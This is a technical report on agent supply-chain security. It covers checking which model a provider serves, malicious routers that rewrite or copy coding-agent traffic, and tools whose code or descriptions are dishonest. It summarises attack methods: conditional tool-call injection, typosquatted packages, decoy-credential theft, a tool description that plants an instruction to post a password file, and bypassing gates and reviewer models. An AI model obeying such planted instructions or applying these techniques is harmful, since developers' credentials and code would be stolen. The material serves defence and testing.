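Those endpoints were inexpensive. The method requires access to the first token the model produces, and it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. It is also so sensitive that a new chip or software library alone can trigger an alarm. An alarm is a reason to repeat the safety tests, but it is not by itself evidence that the model has become less safe.

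### What a provider could prove

Customers infer from outside which model a provider is serving, but the provider could offer proof. The table compares a statistical test with three methods that need the provider's cooperation.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | The answers differ from a reference | The cause, and substitution in a small share of requests | A reference, and a few hundred requests |
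| Attestation | Which software a machine loaded, and which weights if the measurement covers them | Whether that software works correctly | Suitable hardware, and published values to compare with |
| Re-running answers | Sampled answers match given weights and settings | Answers that nobody re-runs | The random seed, and a checker who has the weights |
| Cryptographic proof | Given weights produced this answer by a given computation | Whether those are the assessed weights | Very heavy computation by the provider |

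Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software a machine is running. The server loads the model inside a protected area of the processor, and the hardware computes a short code from what was loaded. The customer then checks the signature and compares the code with a published one. Cai and colleagues evaluated such hardware as a remedy for substitution. For a safety case, the published code has to come from the version that the testers assessed. Otherwise, a match shows only that the model hasn't changed. Attestation wouldn't have stopped the compiler fault of 2025, because the hardware would have correctly confirmed that the server was running the faulty program.

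Re-running works because a model's random choices come from a seed, a number that starts the random generator. A checker with the same weights and seed should get nearly the same tokens, but small numerical differences between machines can change a token. *DiFR* (2025) tries to verify answers despite these differences. For a closed model, only the provider or an auditor it trusts with the weights could check the answers this way.

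Cryptographic proofs require the least trust. The provider attaches to each answer a proof that particular weights produced it, and anyone can check the proof. But Gao and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which one proof took 41 minutes for a small image-recognition model, and they judged that the methods could not scale to language models. The 41-minute figure is four years old, so it doesn't show how long a proof would take today.

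Neither Anthropic's page on model IDs nor OpenAI's page on GPT-6 Astra offers customers any of these proofs. Anthropic's page contains a promise about the weights. That promise is worth having in a contract, but it remains an assumption in the customer's safety case. A company that can't accept this assumption could run an open-weight model on its own machines. It would then know which weights it loaded, but it would also be responsible for any faults in serving the model.

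### What the company can check

The company should first fix the model name by configuring a snapshot wherever the provider offers one. The safety case should give the exact ID, the host, the effort setting and the fallback rule. The harness can compare the model name in each reply with the expected one and stop on a mismatch. This catches configuration mistakes and fallbacks that the provider reports correctly, but not a provider that misreports the name. The safety case should also give the snapshot's retirement date as the deadline for a new assessment.

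The next check is to send the model a fixed set of prompts on a schedule. On the day of the trial, an engineer sends 25 prompts ten times each and stores the answers. A weekly job sends the same prompts again and uses the permutation test to compare the new answers with the stored ones. With a 1% threshold, it would raise a false alarm about once every two years. Some prompts should offer the model a choice of tools, because an agent's choice of tool matters more to safety than its wording. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD test to choices of this kind. It records which option the model picks in each prepared situation and counts two picks as similar only if both the situation and the option match.

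This schedule would catch a new version under the same name more readily than an intermittent fault. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, a batch of 250 would probably include at least one bad answer, but the distance would be less than a ten-thousandth of what a complete switch would produce. At 16% of requests, it would still be under 3% of that value. Sticky routing could make a single test session either much worse than this or entirely clean. Simple checks on the agent's daily output are better suited to such faults. A sudden rise in syntax errors, failed tool calls or characters from an unexpected alphabet would have been visible in August 2025, and Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters afterwards.

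The company can also send the same prompts to the provider's direct endpoint and through its normal path, within the same hour and with identical settings. If the answers differ, a likely cause is something between the company and the provider, such as a router that sends requests elsewhere. But the direct endpoint can be the less reliable of the two. In 2025 the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in Anthropic's worst hour, but peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform.

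## Routers and proxies: does traffic between agent and provider arrive unaltered and uncopied

The third assumption in the company's safety case is that nobody alters or copies the traffic between the agent and the provider. If somebody alters a reply, the agent may run a command that the model didn't generate. Copying doesn't change the agent's behavior, so the company can lose source code or access keys without noticing.

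### Two encrypted connections

The router can read the traffic in plain text without breaking any encryption. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind https addresses, protects a message between a client and the server it connects to. The harness connects to the router because an engineer entered the router's address in the harness's settings.

Stricter TLS settings don't prevent a router from reading or altering traffic. The harness can accept only one particular certificate, or the harness and router can authenticate each other. Either measure confirms that the harness has reached the right router, but not that the router passed on the reply unchanged. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) reports an experiment that put a distinct marker in the prompt, the response and the provider credential. An ordinary gateway could read all three.

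A coding agent exposes more data to a router than a chat user does. The harness usually resends the history with each request, so a key that the agent reads once passes through the router many times before the task ends.

Routers can also forward traffic to other routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) repeats an example in which a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace. The reseller uses an aggregator, the aggregator uses the commercial router OpenRouter, and OpenRouter contacts the company that hosts the model. The developer has configured only the reseller's address and can't see the rest of the path. If each of the three intermediaries had a 2% chance of tampering, the chance that at least one tampered could be as high as 6%. An honest router further along couldn't tell that another had changed the message.

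### What a router can change or take

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) divides the attacks into two classes. In payload injection, the router rewrites a tool call on its way back to the agent. For example, it might keep an install command but replace the installer's address with one the attacker controls. The result is still a valid tool call, so the harness doesn't detect the change. In secret exfiltration, the router changes nothing but copies keys, file contents or anything else of value.

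Two variants make injection harder to catch. One replaces a package name with a near-identical name that the attacker has registered, such as "reqeusts" for the Python package "requests". The command still downloads from the usual registry, so a check on network addresses lets it through. The other variant is conditional delivery, in which the router injects nothing until a condition is met, such as a keyword, a time of day, a number of requests, or a sign that the harness runs commands without asking the developer.

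### The study of 428 routers

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers on the marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected another 400 free routers from public communities. According to Crosley, who worked from the full paper, they tested each router by opening an account, sending a coding agent's traffic through it, and running every returned tool call in a sandbox. The tasks, some from a public command-line benchmark, required shell commands, package installs and file changes. The sandbox recorded network connections, changed files and unusual processes, and a second agent reviewed the suspicious cases. A router counted as injecting malicious code only if it turned a tool call into a command or dependency that an attacker controlled.

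To detect copying, the researchers sent decoy credentials through the routers, including keys for Amazon's cloud service (AWS) and the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet that held a little Ethereum. Nobody else had a legitimate reason to use these credentials.

| Behaviour observed | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection until a condition was met | 0 | 2 |
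| Led to use of a decoy AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the decoy wallet | 0 | 1 |

Copying was therefore more common than rewriting in this sample, and 17 is a minimum, because a router could have stored the keys without using them. The paid sample is too small for a useful comparison with the free one. One router in 28 is 3.6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 18%, which includes the 2% found among the free routers.

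The two routers that injected code only under certain conditions are the most troubling for anyone who plans to test. One began after 50 requests. The other did so only when the session appeared to run commands without approval and the project was written in Rust or Go. A company that tested the second router on a Python project would see nothing wrong, however many requests it sent. The 3/n rule for clean test records doesn't help here, because the tests never include the conditions that trigger the injection. Other routers in the sample may have had triggers that the researchers didn't meet, so the count of nine is also a minimum.

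The sample represents a cheap, informal market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones were built from two open-source templates. Liu and colleagues left out enterprise and invitation-only services and did not test well-known ones such as OpenRouter, so their percentages don't estimate the chance that the company's own router is malicious. The results show that some operators carry out these attacks, and that paying for a router doesn't guarantee that its operator is honest.

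### Honest routers with dishonest neighbours

A router whose operator means no harm can still forward traffic through somebody else's malicious system. In the first of two tests of this, Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in Chinese forums and chat groups where router operators were active. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, and traffic from more than seven Codex sessions became visible. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a router operator, an unrelated person or a longer chain of resellers had reused the key.

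The researchers also set up relays with deliberately weak security on 20 domains and 20 network addresses. The relays drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and other people later routed agent traffic through them, about two billion tokens in total. The traffic contained 99 credentials from 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so an attacker could have rewritten a command without disguising it. The developers had no way to see that their traffic was passing through a stranger's relay.

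### Whether the agent notices

Liu and colleagues built a proxy that carries out all four attacks and connected it to four agent programs: OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code. None of the programs checked whether a reply matched what the provider had sent. The altered calls were valid in every case of ordinary injection and in 99.6% of package swaps. These figures measure how often the agents could read the altered calls, not how often they ran them. A permission prompt or a sandbox could still block a call.

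In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how altered tool calls affect the repository. They wrote 400 malicious calls, 100 each for running harmful code, inserting bugs, stealing private data and corrupting dependencies. They recorded ordinary runs on three real bug-fixing tasks, then replayed them with one malicious call inserted at a random turn. Because the replayed replies were otherwise the same, the inserted call was the likely cause of any difference. They tested each configuration in 1,200 runs.

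The researchers inserted the call in four ways:

1. They replaced the whole reply with the malicious call.
2. They added the call to the genuine reply.
3. They added the call and had a model rewrite the explanation to fit it.
4. They generated a new reply, token by token, from a mixture of the model's ordinary predictions and its predictions when told to include the call.

The rewritten explanation gives a developer who reads it a plausible reason for the command. In one run, the agent was fixing a false warning in SQLFluff, a tool that checks database code. At the fourth turn, the inserted call downloaded a script from a remote server and ran it without prior review.

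Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the malicious calls in any configuration tested, including some meant to be restrictive. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but the restriction is an instruction to the model, and the inserted call did not come from the model. Several agents have an automatic review, but the review request passes through the same router, which can tamper with the answer. With four different models behind Claude Code, the share of tasks completed fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at results might not suspect anything.

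Fu and colleagues excluded modes in which a person approves each command, so the zero does not apply to a developer who reads a command and refuses it. The study used only three tasks, ran each combination of task and malicious call once per configuration, and relied on attacks the researchers wrote. It is good evidence that an altered call can get through an agent's automatic defences, but it doesn't show how often attacks by real routers would succeed.

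### Defences on the developer's machine

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a customer can install without help from the provider. All the results come from synthetic commands, not from traffic through real routers.

| Defence | Ordinary injection | Package swap | Conditional injection | Harmless commands flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
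| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Local log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

The policy gate blocks shell commands that download from an unlisted address or install an unlisted package. Its few false alarms came from copies of installers at unlisted addresses. But when an attacker knew about the gate, every sample got past it. The attacker could host the malicious file at an approved address, or first place a script on the machine and later have an innocent-looking command run it. Crosley also points out that the paper describes the gate inconsistently. In one description it checks only addresses, so it would miss the misspelled package.

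Anomaly screening scores each tool call on features such as risky shell patterns. At a false alarm rate of 6.7%, an agent that runs 1,000 harmless commands a day would trigger about 67 alarms, and few developers would keep reading them. With false alarms limited to 1% of commands, the method catches 43.5% of ordinary injections and almost none of the package swaps.

Fu and colleagues tested a similar gate, and it stopped only 30.8% to 44.1% of the malicious calls. The results probably differ because the studies used different attacks. Liu and colleagues tested changed addresses and packages, which the gate checks for. In Fu and colleagues' study, 123 of the 400 calls created or edited a file, and a bug written into a source file often involves no new address or package.

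Fu and colleagues also had a separate model review each pending call, reaching it through the provider's official address so that the router couldn't interfere. Depending on the model and the type of injection, the reviewer stopped between 39.1% and 64.4% of the malicious calls. Between 9% and 53% of the calls the reviewers blocked were harmless. Calls that edited existing files never triggered a review in these experiments, which is a serious gap for a coding agent.

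The company should still install the gate, because it takes few resources and stops crude attacks. But the company should not multiply the miss rates of the gate and the reviewer as if they were independent, because a bug inserted by editing a file would get past both.

### Signed responses

Every defence on the developer's machine has to guess from its content whether a tool call is genuine. Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their replies instead, much as mail servers sign outgoing email so that the recipient can detect changes. The procedure would have three steps:

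1. The harness includes a nonce, a random number it uses only once, in its request.
2. The provider signs a record that contains the nonce, the model's name, the tool's name, the arguments and the reason the reply ended.
3. The harness checks the signature with the provider's public key and runs the tool call only if it is valid.

A router that changed an argument would invalidate the signature, and it couldn't reuse an old signed reply because the nonce wouldn't match. The harness would also have to refuse unsigned replies, or the router could remove the signature.

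Signing would not prevent copying, because the router reads the request before the provider signs anything. The router could also still alter the request, because the proposed record covers the reply. If the router adds "also run this script" to the developer's instructions, the provider will correctly sign whatever the model produces. When replies are streamed, a coding agent may act on a tool call before the whole reply has arrived, so a signature at the end would come too late for the agent to check it before acting.

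Customers can't add this protection themselves. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed tool calls, and of no mechanism for signing them in the MCP specification. Even with signatures, the previous assumption would still be needed, because the signed model name would only be the provider's own statement about which model had answered.

### Routers sealed in hardware

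*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a router that needs no cooperation from providers. AEGIS keeps the plain text of messages inside an enclave, a part of the machine that even its operating system can't read. The operator can still run the router, choose accounts and send bills, but has no access to the messages.

The customer must first establish which program is running in the enclave. The operator publishes the source code of the relay, the small program that handles messages, and records a signed description of the build in a public log. The customer reviews the code, rebuilds it, and stores the resulting measurement, the short code that an attestation contains. At the start of each session, a helper on the developer's machine asks the enclave for an attestation and checks that its measurement matches the stored one and that it belongs to the current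 connection. The helper releases the request only if both checks succeed. The relay then forwards the request unchanged, and only to addresses built into the measured program.

In tests, all four attacks from the router study succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. AEGIS added little delay compared with the real model calls in the tests, which took about a second. A small request took a median of 5.7 milliseconds longer than with no router, and the hardware protection accounted for 2.0 of those milliseconds. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request.

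The design replaces trust in the operator with trust in several other things:

- The enclave hardware has to resist attack, and researchers have broken other enclaves before.
- Somebody has to review the 851 lines of the relay competently. In a small trial with ten planted faults, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight.
- The provider has to be honest, and so do the certificate authorities that vouch for its web address.
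- The operator still sees the size and timing of messages. Earlier work has reconstructed text from such patterns.

Provider keys also remain in storage outside the enclave, so an attacker who broke into the machine could steal them, but couldn't read the developers' conversations. Because the relay passes everything on unchanged, it can't translate between different providers' formats, and that translation is one reason companies use routers. The restriction hardly matters for a company with a single provider, but such a company may not need a router at all.

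### The router on the company's own server

The company in the running example avoids one danger described in the router study, because no stranger operates its router. But it still depends on whoever wrote the router's software. Events in 2026 at LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router, show what that dependence can lead to.

On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. They had first compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the two attacks to one campaign. Berri AI, which maintains LiteLLM, traced the break-in to using Trivy in its build process, according to VPN Central's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise*. The malicious versions searched for cloud credentials, server keys, cryptocurrency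 wallets and files of stored passwords. Because LiteLLM runs between the agent and the provider, malicious code in it could also have rewritten tool calls.

Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* follows the router study in attributing the release to dependency confusion, in which a build process fetches an attacker's package instead of the intended one. The later investigations are more convincing because they trace the release to stolen publishing access. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* says the attackers used a stolen PyPI token.

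The malicious code was in the published packages and not in LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, according to VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions*. Even a careful review of the source would have missed it. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* reports that the first package appeared at 10:39 UTC and that PyPI quarantined the project about three hours later, at 13:38. The rapid response was partly luck, as researchers noticed the attack because a mistake in the malware crashed their system, according to Integrity360.

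Ordinary flaws can expose the same keys. On 1 October 2026, a public database of flaws in Python packages added eleven entries for LiteLLM, most of which had been public elsewhere since June. Crosley considers CVE-2026-84377 the most urgent. It let any authenticated user make the router send its provider keys to an address the user chose. LiteLLM had checked requests against a list of forbidden settings, but the list was incomplete and the check skipped nested fields. The agent holds a key to the router, so an attacker who controlled the agent could have exploited the flaw.

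Waiting one week before installing updates would have worked for both events. Immediate updates would have installed the malicious versions, which PyPI removed within hours, and slow ones would have left the flaw open. LiteLLM released the first fixes for the flaw on 9 August and published its advisory on 26 August, so a company that was a week behind would have had the fix before most attackers knew about the problem. A week won't always be right, and the company should install a fix sooner if attackers are already using the flaw. Versions from 1.97.0 onwards are outside the ranges recorded for all eleven entries.

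### Testing the path

The company should first list every hop between the harness and the provider. An engineer reads the address in the harness settings, then the addresses in the router's configuration, and so on until the path reaches the provider. Any other company that operates a hop should say in writing where it forwards requests. The company can allow its own router to connect only to the provider's addresses and raise an alarm on any other attempt. This restriction would also have blocked the direct theft of keys through the LiteLLM flaw. If the company has its own provider account, the number of requests on the provider's usage page should match the number that the agents sent.

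Decoy credentials can help detect copying. The engineer creates keys that have no permissions and trigger an alarm when used, then sends one set through the router by placing the keys in a prompt, in a file the agent will read and in the output of a tool. The engineer sends a second set directly to the provider's endpoint, bypassing the router. If somebody uses a key from the first set only, the router is the most likely source of the leak. An alarm is hard to interpret if the decoys also appear elsewhere, such as in a shared repository. The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nobody copied the traffic, because a thief may store keys for months or recognise them as decoys.

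A company can run an exact test for alteration on its own router by replacing the provider with a small server that returns stored replies containing tool calls, then checking that the same tool calls reach the harness. If somebody else operates the router, an engineer can send the same prompts both through the router and directly to the provider, and look for commands, addresses or packages that appear only in the routed replies. Differences in wording prove little, because two genuine replies to the same prompt often differ. Either test should run well past 50 requests, with command approval turned off inside an isolated machine, and should include package installs and every programming language the company uses. A clean result still applies only to the conditions tested.

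The harness should also keep a hash of every raw reply before it acts on it. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes. It records only what the harness received, so the company needs a copy from the other side of the router to compare it with, such as the stored replies in the exact test. Liu and colleagues' log also records the request, the response and the router's address. Entries averaged about 1.26 kilobytes in their tests, so half a million would take up about 630 megabytes. Engineers should remove secrets from the entries and keep them where the router can't change them. If the company then learned that its router had run a malicious version for three hours, engineers could use the log to find which sessions had passed through it and which keys to replace.

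## Tools: do they do what their descriptions and code claim

A tool call that reaches the harness unaltered can still do harm, because the tool that carries it out may not work as described. The fourth assumption in the company's safety case, that the tools do what they claim, combines four separate claims:

1. The tool's code does only what its publisher declares.
2. The description that the model reads is honest.
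3. Neither the code nor the description changes after approval without notice.
4. The results that the tool returns are true.

Each claim can fail by itself. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an image-generation tool with undeclared code that reads the user's SSH key, which gives access to other machines, and sends it to a stranger. A dishonest description can do harm even when the code is harmless. Suppose the code of the issue tracker's comment tool only posts comments, as declared, but the tool's description includes an instruction to add the project's password file "for verification". The model then posts the passwords in a ticket.

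An unannounced change to a tool can invalidate even a careful review. For example, an engineer might approve the comment tool on Monday, and the operator might add the sentence about the password file on Thursday. A tool can also return a false result without hidden code, a misleading description or any intent to harm. If the tracker's search tool reads an old cache and returns "no open security tickets" when there are three, the agent may go ahead with a release.

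The risk also depends on where the code runs. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool installed on the user's machine inherits the agent's access to files, including stored credentials. The company's tracker server runs on its operator's machines, so its code can't open files on a developer's laptop. But the server receives everything the agent sends it and can use whatever access to the tracker the company has granted, and nobody at the company can read its code.

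### How an MCP server presents its tools

The harness asks an MCP server for its list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that defines the arguments the tool accepts. After a call, the server returns text, images or structured data for the model to read. The server's operator therefore controls both the text the model uses to choose a tool and the model's main evidence of what the tool did.

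A tool's description matters even if the agent never uses the tool. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, note that descriptions and other metadata can bias a model's decisions before any tool has run. An engineer who reviews only the tools the agent calls could miss this effect.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, requires the harness to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Annotations are optional labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive". A March post from Model Context Protocol (2026) calls all of them hints. If a server omits them, the default is to treat the tool as able to change things, possibly destructively. A harness that skips approval for tools labelled read-only therefore relies on the server's labels being accurate.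 The requirement is about annotations, but the tool's description comes from the same server and is no more reliable.

Under the same specification, a person should be able to refuse any tool call, and the harness should show the arguments before it sends them. Servers must validate their inputs and clean up their outputs, but a dishonest server operator can ignore these rules. If a server publishes a schema for its results, the harness should check each result against it. This check confirms only the form of the result, so a ticket marked "closed" passes even if it is still open.

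The specification's rules on changes are also weak. A server may change its tools at any time. If it offers change notices, the specification recommends, but does not require, that it send them to subscribed clients. The listed fields of a tool definition include no version number, hash or signature, so the harness has to detect changes itself.

The July version of the Model Context Protocol affects when the harness has to check tool definitions. It removes the opening handshake and requires every tool list to carry a freshness time, which sets how long the harness can reuse the list (Model Context Protocol, 2026, list of changes). The specification's example uses five minutes, so a definition could easily change during a long ticket. Any request can also now go to any running copy of the server (Model Context Protocol, 2026, announcement), so two consecutive calls may run different code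 if the operator is halfway through an update.

### Malicious skills on a public registry

In early 2026, a large attack called ClawHavoc targeted ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. The attackers published skills with malicious code and false descriptions. They presented the skills as wallet, trading and productivity tools, but according to Qu and colleagues, the skills could steal browser data, SSH credentials, cryptocurrency wallets, stored passwords and documents.

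Counts of the malicious skills differ. Qu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 1,000 from the security company Koi Security, but elsewhere in the paper they say there were hundreds. The headline of a February news story in their references gives 341. The investigators may have counted at different times or by different rules. There is little doubt that such attacks happened, because Trend Micro, another security company, also reported malicious OpenClaw skills that spread a known password stealer for Macs.

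These counts don't give the share of tools that are malicious. *Malicious agent skills in the wild*, a 2026 study cited by Hu and colleagues, found that share to be low. *Large-scale security analysis of AI agent skills*, cited by Qu and colleagues, found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 skills. Many of these vulnerabilities are probably ordinary mistakes, so this figure doesn't measure malice either.

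### What scanners miss

A company could try to filter out malicious tools by scanning their code before installation. To test how well this works, Hu and colleagues created 1,300 small malicious tools, 100 for each of 13 behaviours, such as searching for stored credentials, deleting files or slowing the agent down. They also added the same behaviours to 5,727 real tools and checked a sample of 130, which still worked as advertised. For comparison, they scanned 4,846 unmodified tools from 1,147 code repositories.

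VirusTotal combines many antivirus products, while Bandit and Semgrep look for suspicious patterns in source code. The products from Tencent, Cisco and AntGroup use language models to examine agent tools. The table averages the study's separate results for each behaviour and tool category.

| Scanner | Standalone malicious tools missed | Malicious code in real tools missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
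|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | Nearly 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| All six combined | 26% | 8% | 66% |

The combined scanner flags a tool if any of the six scanners does. It missed only 8% of the malicious code in real tools, but it also flagged 66% of the harmless repositories, so it would have flagged many of those tools before anyone tampered with them. Two of the researchers inspected 200 flagged tools from the unmodified set and found no explicit malicious behaviour, which suggests that most of these flags were false.

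The combined scanner's accuracy in the study was 81.4%. A scanner that flagged every sample would have scored 86%, because 86% of the samples used to calculate accuracy were malicious.

The false alarms matter more when malicious tools are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate tools are malicious, and that the rate for repositories also applies to single tools. The combined scanner would flag about 9 of the 10 malicious tools and about 650 of the 990 harmless ones, so a flagged tool would have only a 1.4% chance of being malicious. Cisco's scanner would flag about four malicious tools and six harmless ones, few enough for an engineer to investigate, but it would miss the other six malicious tools.

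Results also vary by behaviour. When code was hidden in real tools, Cisco's scanner caught 80% of the code that sent local files to a remote server, 10% of the code that searched for credentials, and none of the code that inserted false records into a database. The company should therefore choose a scanner by the harm it most wants to prevent, and give a clean scan little weight. Attackers can also run public scanners and revise a tool until it passes. The company can't scan the tracker server, because the operator doesn't share its code.

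### Four conditions for a secure agent

Qu and colleagues try to define what a secure agent as a whole requires. They compare an agent to a compiler, which is correct if the program it produces does what the source code prescribes. An agent turns a request into tool calls and should likewise preserve what the user meant. They call this property intent-to-execution integrity and divide it into four conditions:

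- Tool integrity: every component keeps to its declared interface and documented behaviour, without hidden side effects.
- Instruction integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user and not to text planted in the data.
- Data flow integrity: sensitive data doesn't reach destinations where it is not allowed.
- Judgment integrity: irrelevant material in the data doesn't change the agent's decisions.

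They express judgment integrity as an equation:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's request, d is the data the agent has to read, J is the agent's decision, and δ is any planted material that doesn't change the correct answer, such as a sentence in a code change that calls the change the best work in the company.

Qu and colleagues argue that the four conditions are sufficient together because, at any step, an agent can only reason about data, construct a tool call, or run one. Judgment integrity protects the reasoning. Instruction integrity prevents the agent from choosing a call the user didn't intend, and data flow integrity keeps forbidden data out of the call's arguments. Tool integrity protects the call's execution.

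False tool results are a problem for this argument. Suppose a developer tells the agent to delete an old branch if its ticket is closed. The ticket is open, but the tracker server returns "closed", so the agent deletes the branch. The developer gave the instruction, no sensitive data leaked, and judgment integrity doesn't require the agent to ignore the ticket's status, because the status is relevant to the decision.

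The server violated tool integrity only if the definition is read broadly. The violations it lists are side effects, such as reading unrelated files or contacting undisclosed addresses, not wrong answers. "Documented behaviour" could also include returning the right status, which would make a wrong status a violation. But code analysis and sandboxing, the main enforcement methods that Qu and colleagues discuss, would rarely detect a wrong answer.

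Even the broad reading doesn't cover a tool that works as described but draws on a false source. A documentation tool might correctly return a page that wrongly lists an unsafe function as safe. If the "correct answer" in the definition of δ means the answer that the evidence supports, then the false page is relevant and the agent can believe it without violating judgment integrity. If it means the true answer, the agent would have to detect every false statement in its evidence, which it can't do without another source.

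An agent with consistently bad judgment can also satisfy the equation. One that approved every code change would do so, because planted material would never alter its decisions. Qu and colleagues are concerned with attacks, so an agent's own mistakes are arguably outside their scope. But a safety case has to cover those mistakes, so it needs true evidence and competent judgment in addition to the four conditions.

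The conditions are still useful for sorting existing defences. Of the eleven that Qu and colleagues assessed, six were designed mainly against prompt injection and unsafe tool calls and don't address tool integrity. The other five can limit or detect a tool's harmful behaviour, but they don't guarantee that the tool performs only its declared functions. A product that stops every prompt injection would therefore still run a malicious tool when the user's task called for it.

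### Why agreement between models is not integrity

Another approach is to give each tool a trust score. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, survey the mismatch between an agent's fixed permissions and its changing trustworthiness. They propose that an agent should act only if trust exceeds risk by a set margin:

(trust in beliefs × trust in the tool × trust in its results) / risk of the action ≥ threshold

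They define trust in the tool in terms of its supply chain. Signed programs and the provider's own services score high, and unverified third-party extensions score low. But they propose measuring this trust by how consistently different models call the tool, using data from the MCP-Bench benchmark.

Consistent calls are poor evidence of a sound supply chain, because models choose tools by their names, descriptions and schemas and don't normally see the code. If the tracker's operator added code that copied every ticket to a stranger, the models would keep calling the tool and the score would stay the same. An attacker could raise the score by writing a clearer description, and a trustworthy tool with a confusing description would score badly.

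This substitution could change a decision. Suppose trust in beliefs is 1, trust in results is 0.9 and the risk is 0.6. If the tool scores 0.95 because models agree on how to call it, the ratio of trust to risk is 1.43, which is above the threshold of 1.2 in one of the survey's case studies, so the action goes ahead. If the same tool scores 0.2 because it comes from an unverified third party, the ratio is 0.3 and the system blocks the action.

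In the case study, a phone assistant tapped the screen too fast while trying to buy tickets. Shi and colleagues set trust in the tool at about 0.9 on yet another basis, that the request matched the user's past behaviour. Agreement between models is better suited to finding ambiguous descriptions. If three models choose three different tools for the same ticket, somebody should rewrite the descriptions.

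### Hashes, signed manifests and registries

Software publishers already have ways to control what customers install. With a pinned hash, the company stores a hash of the approved version and refuses anything that doesn't match. A manifest is a file that lists a tool's components and can include its description and the permissions it needs. The publisher signs the manifest so that customers can detect changes. A registry's operator may also review entries and remove bad ones.

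| Control | Code does only what is declared | Description is honest | No change without notice | Results are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned hash | No | No | Yes, for anything the company can hash | No |
| Signed manifest | No, but it provides a declaration to test against | No, but it shows who signed it | Partly, because the publisher can sign a new version | No |
| Registry | Partly, if the operator reviews code | Partly, if the operator reviews descriptions | Partly, if published versions can't change | No |

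Pinning protects the company from a surprise update, but it keeps a malicious tool in place if the approved version was already malicious. Signatures help most when an attacker can publish a package but can't sign it. In the LiteLLM attack, a stolen publishing token was enough to publish malicious versions. An installer that also required a signature from a key stored elsewhere would have rejected them, unless the attackers had also stolen that key. The protection a registry offers depends on how well its operators review entries, and ClawHavoc shows that a listing alone is weak evidence of safety.

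The company can pin the descriptions it receives from the tracker server but not the code on the operator's machines. A signed manifest would list the server's code, but the company would need attestation from the operator's hardware to establish that the server is running the listed code.

Researchers have little direct evidence on how well many of these controls work against attacks on agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) lists signing and provenance checks among the measures meant to prevent attacks. The review found 660 pairings of a specific safeguard with a specific attack, of which researchers had directly tested only 278 (42%).

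### Testing the tools

To compare a tool's declared and observed effects, an engineer first lists what the tool should read, change and contact. The engineer then runs it on an isolated machine with decoy files and fake credentials, and records every file it opens, process it starts and connection it makes. Anything outside the list needs an explanation before approval. The 13 behaviours that Hu and colleagues tested make a reasonable checklist. It should include processor use and response time, because a tool may waste resources without accessing a forbidden file. The engineer should vary the repository, the date and the inputs, since a tool may misbehave only under certain conditions.

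The tracker server needs a different test, because the engineer can't watch the machine it runs on. Instead, the engineer can create a test project in the tracker, call each tool, and read the tracker's own change history. A tool meant to add a comment should not also change who can view the ticket. This test can't show whether the server keeps copies of what it reads, so the company should limit the server's access to the projects the agent needs.

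The harness should compare tool definitions with the approved ones by hash at start-up and whenever it refreshes the list. It should fetch the list with the agent's own credentials, because the specification lets a server show different tools to different users. The hash should cover the whole definition, not just the description. Under the July version, a schema can mark an argument to be copied into a header that network intermediaries can read, so a schema change could expose data even if the description stays the same. The harness should also sort the tools before hashing them, because the specification recommends a stable order but doesn't require one. If a definition changes, the harness should disable that tool until an engineer has read the change.

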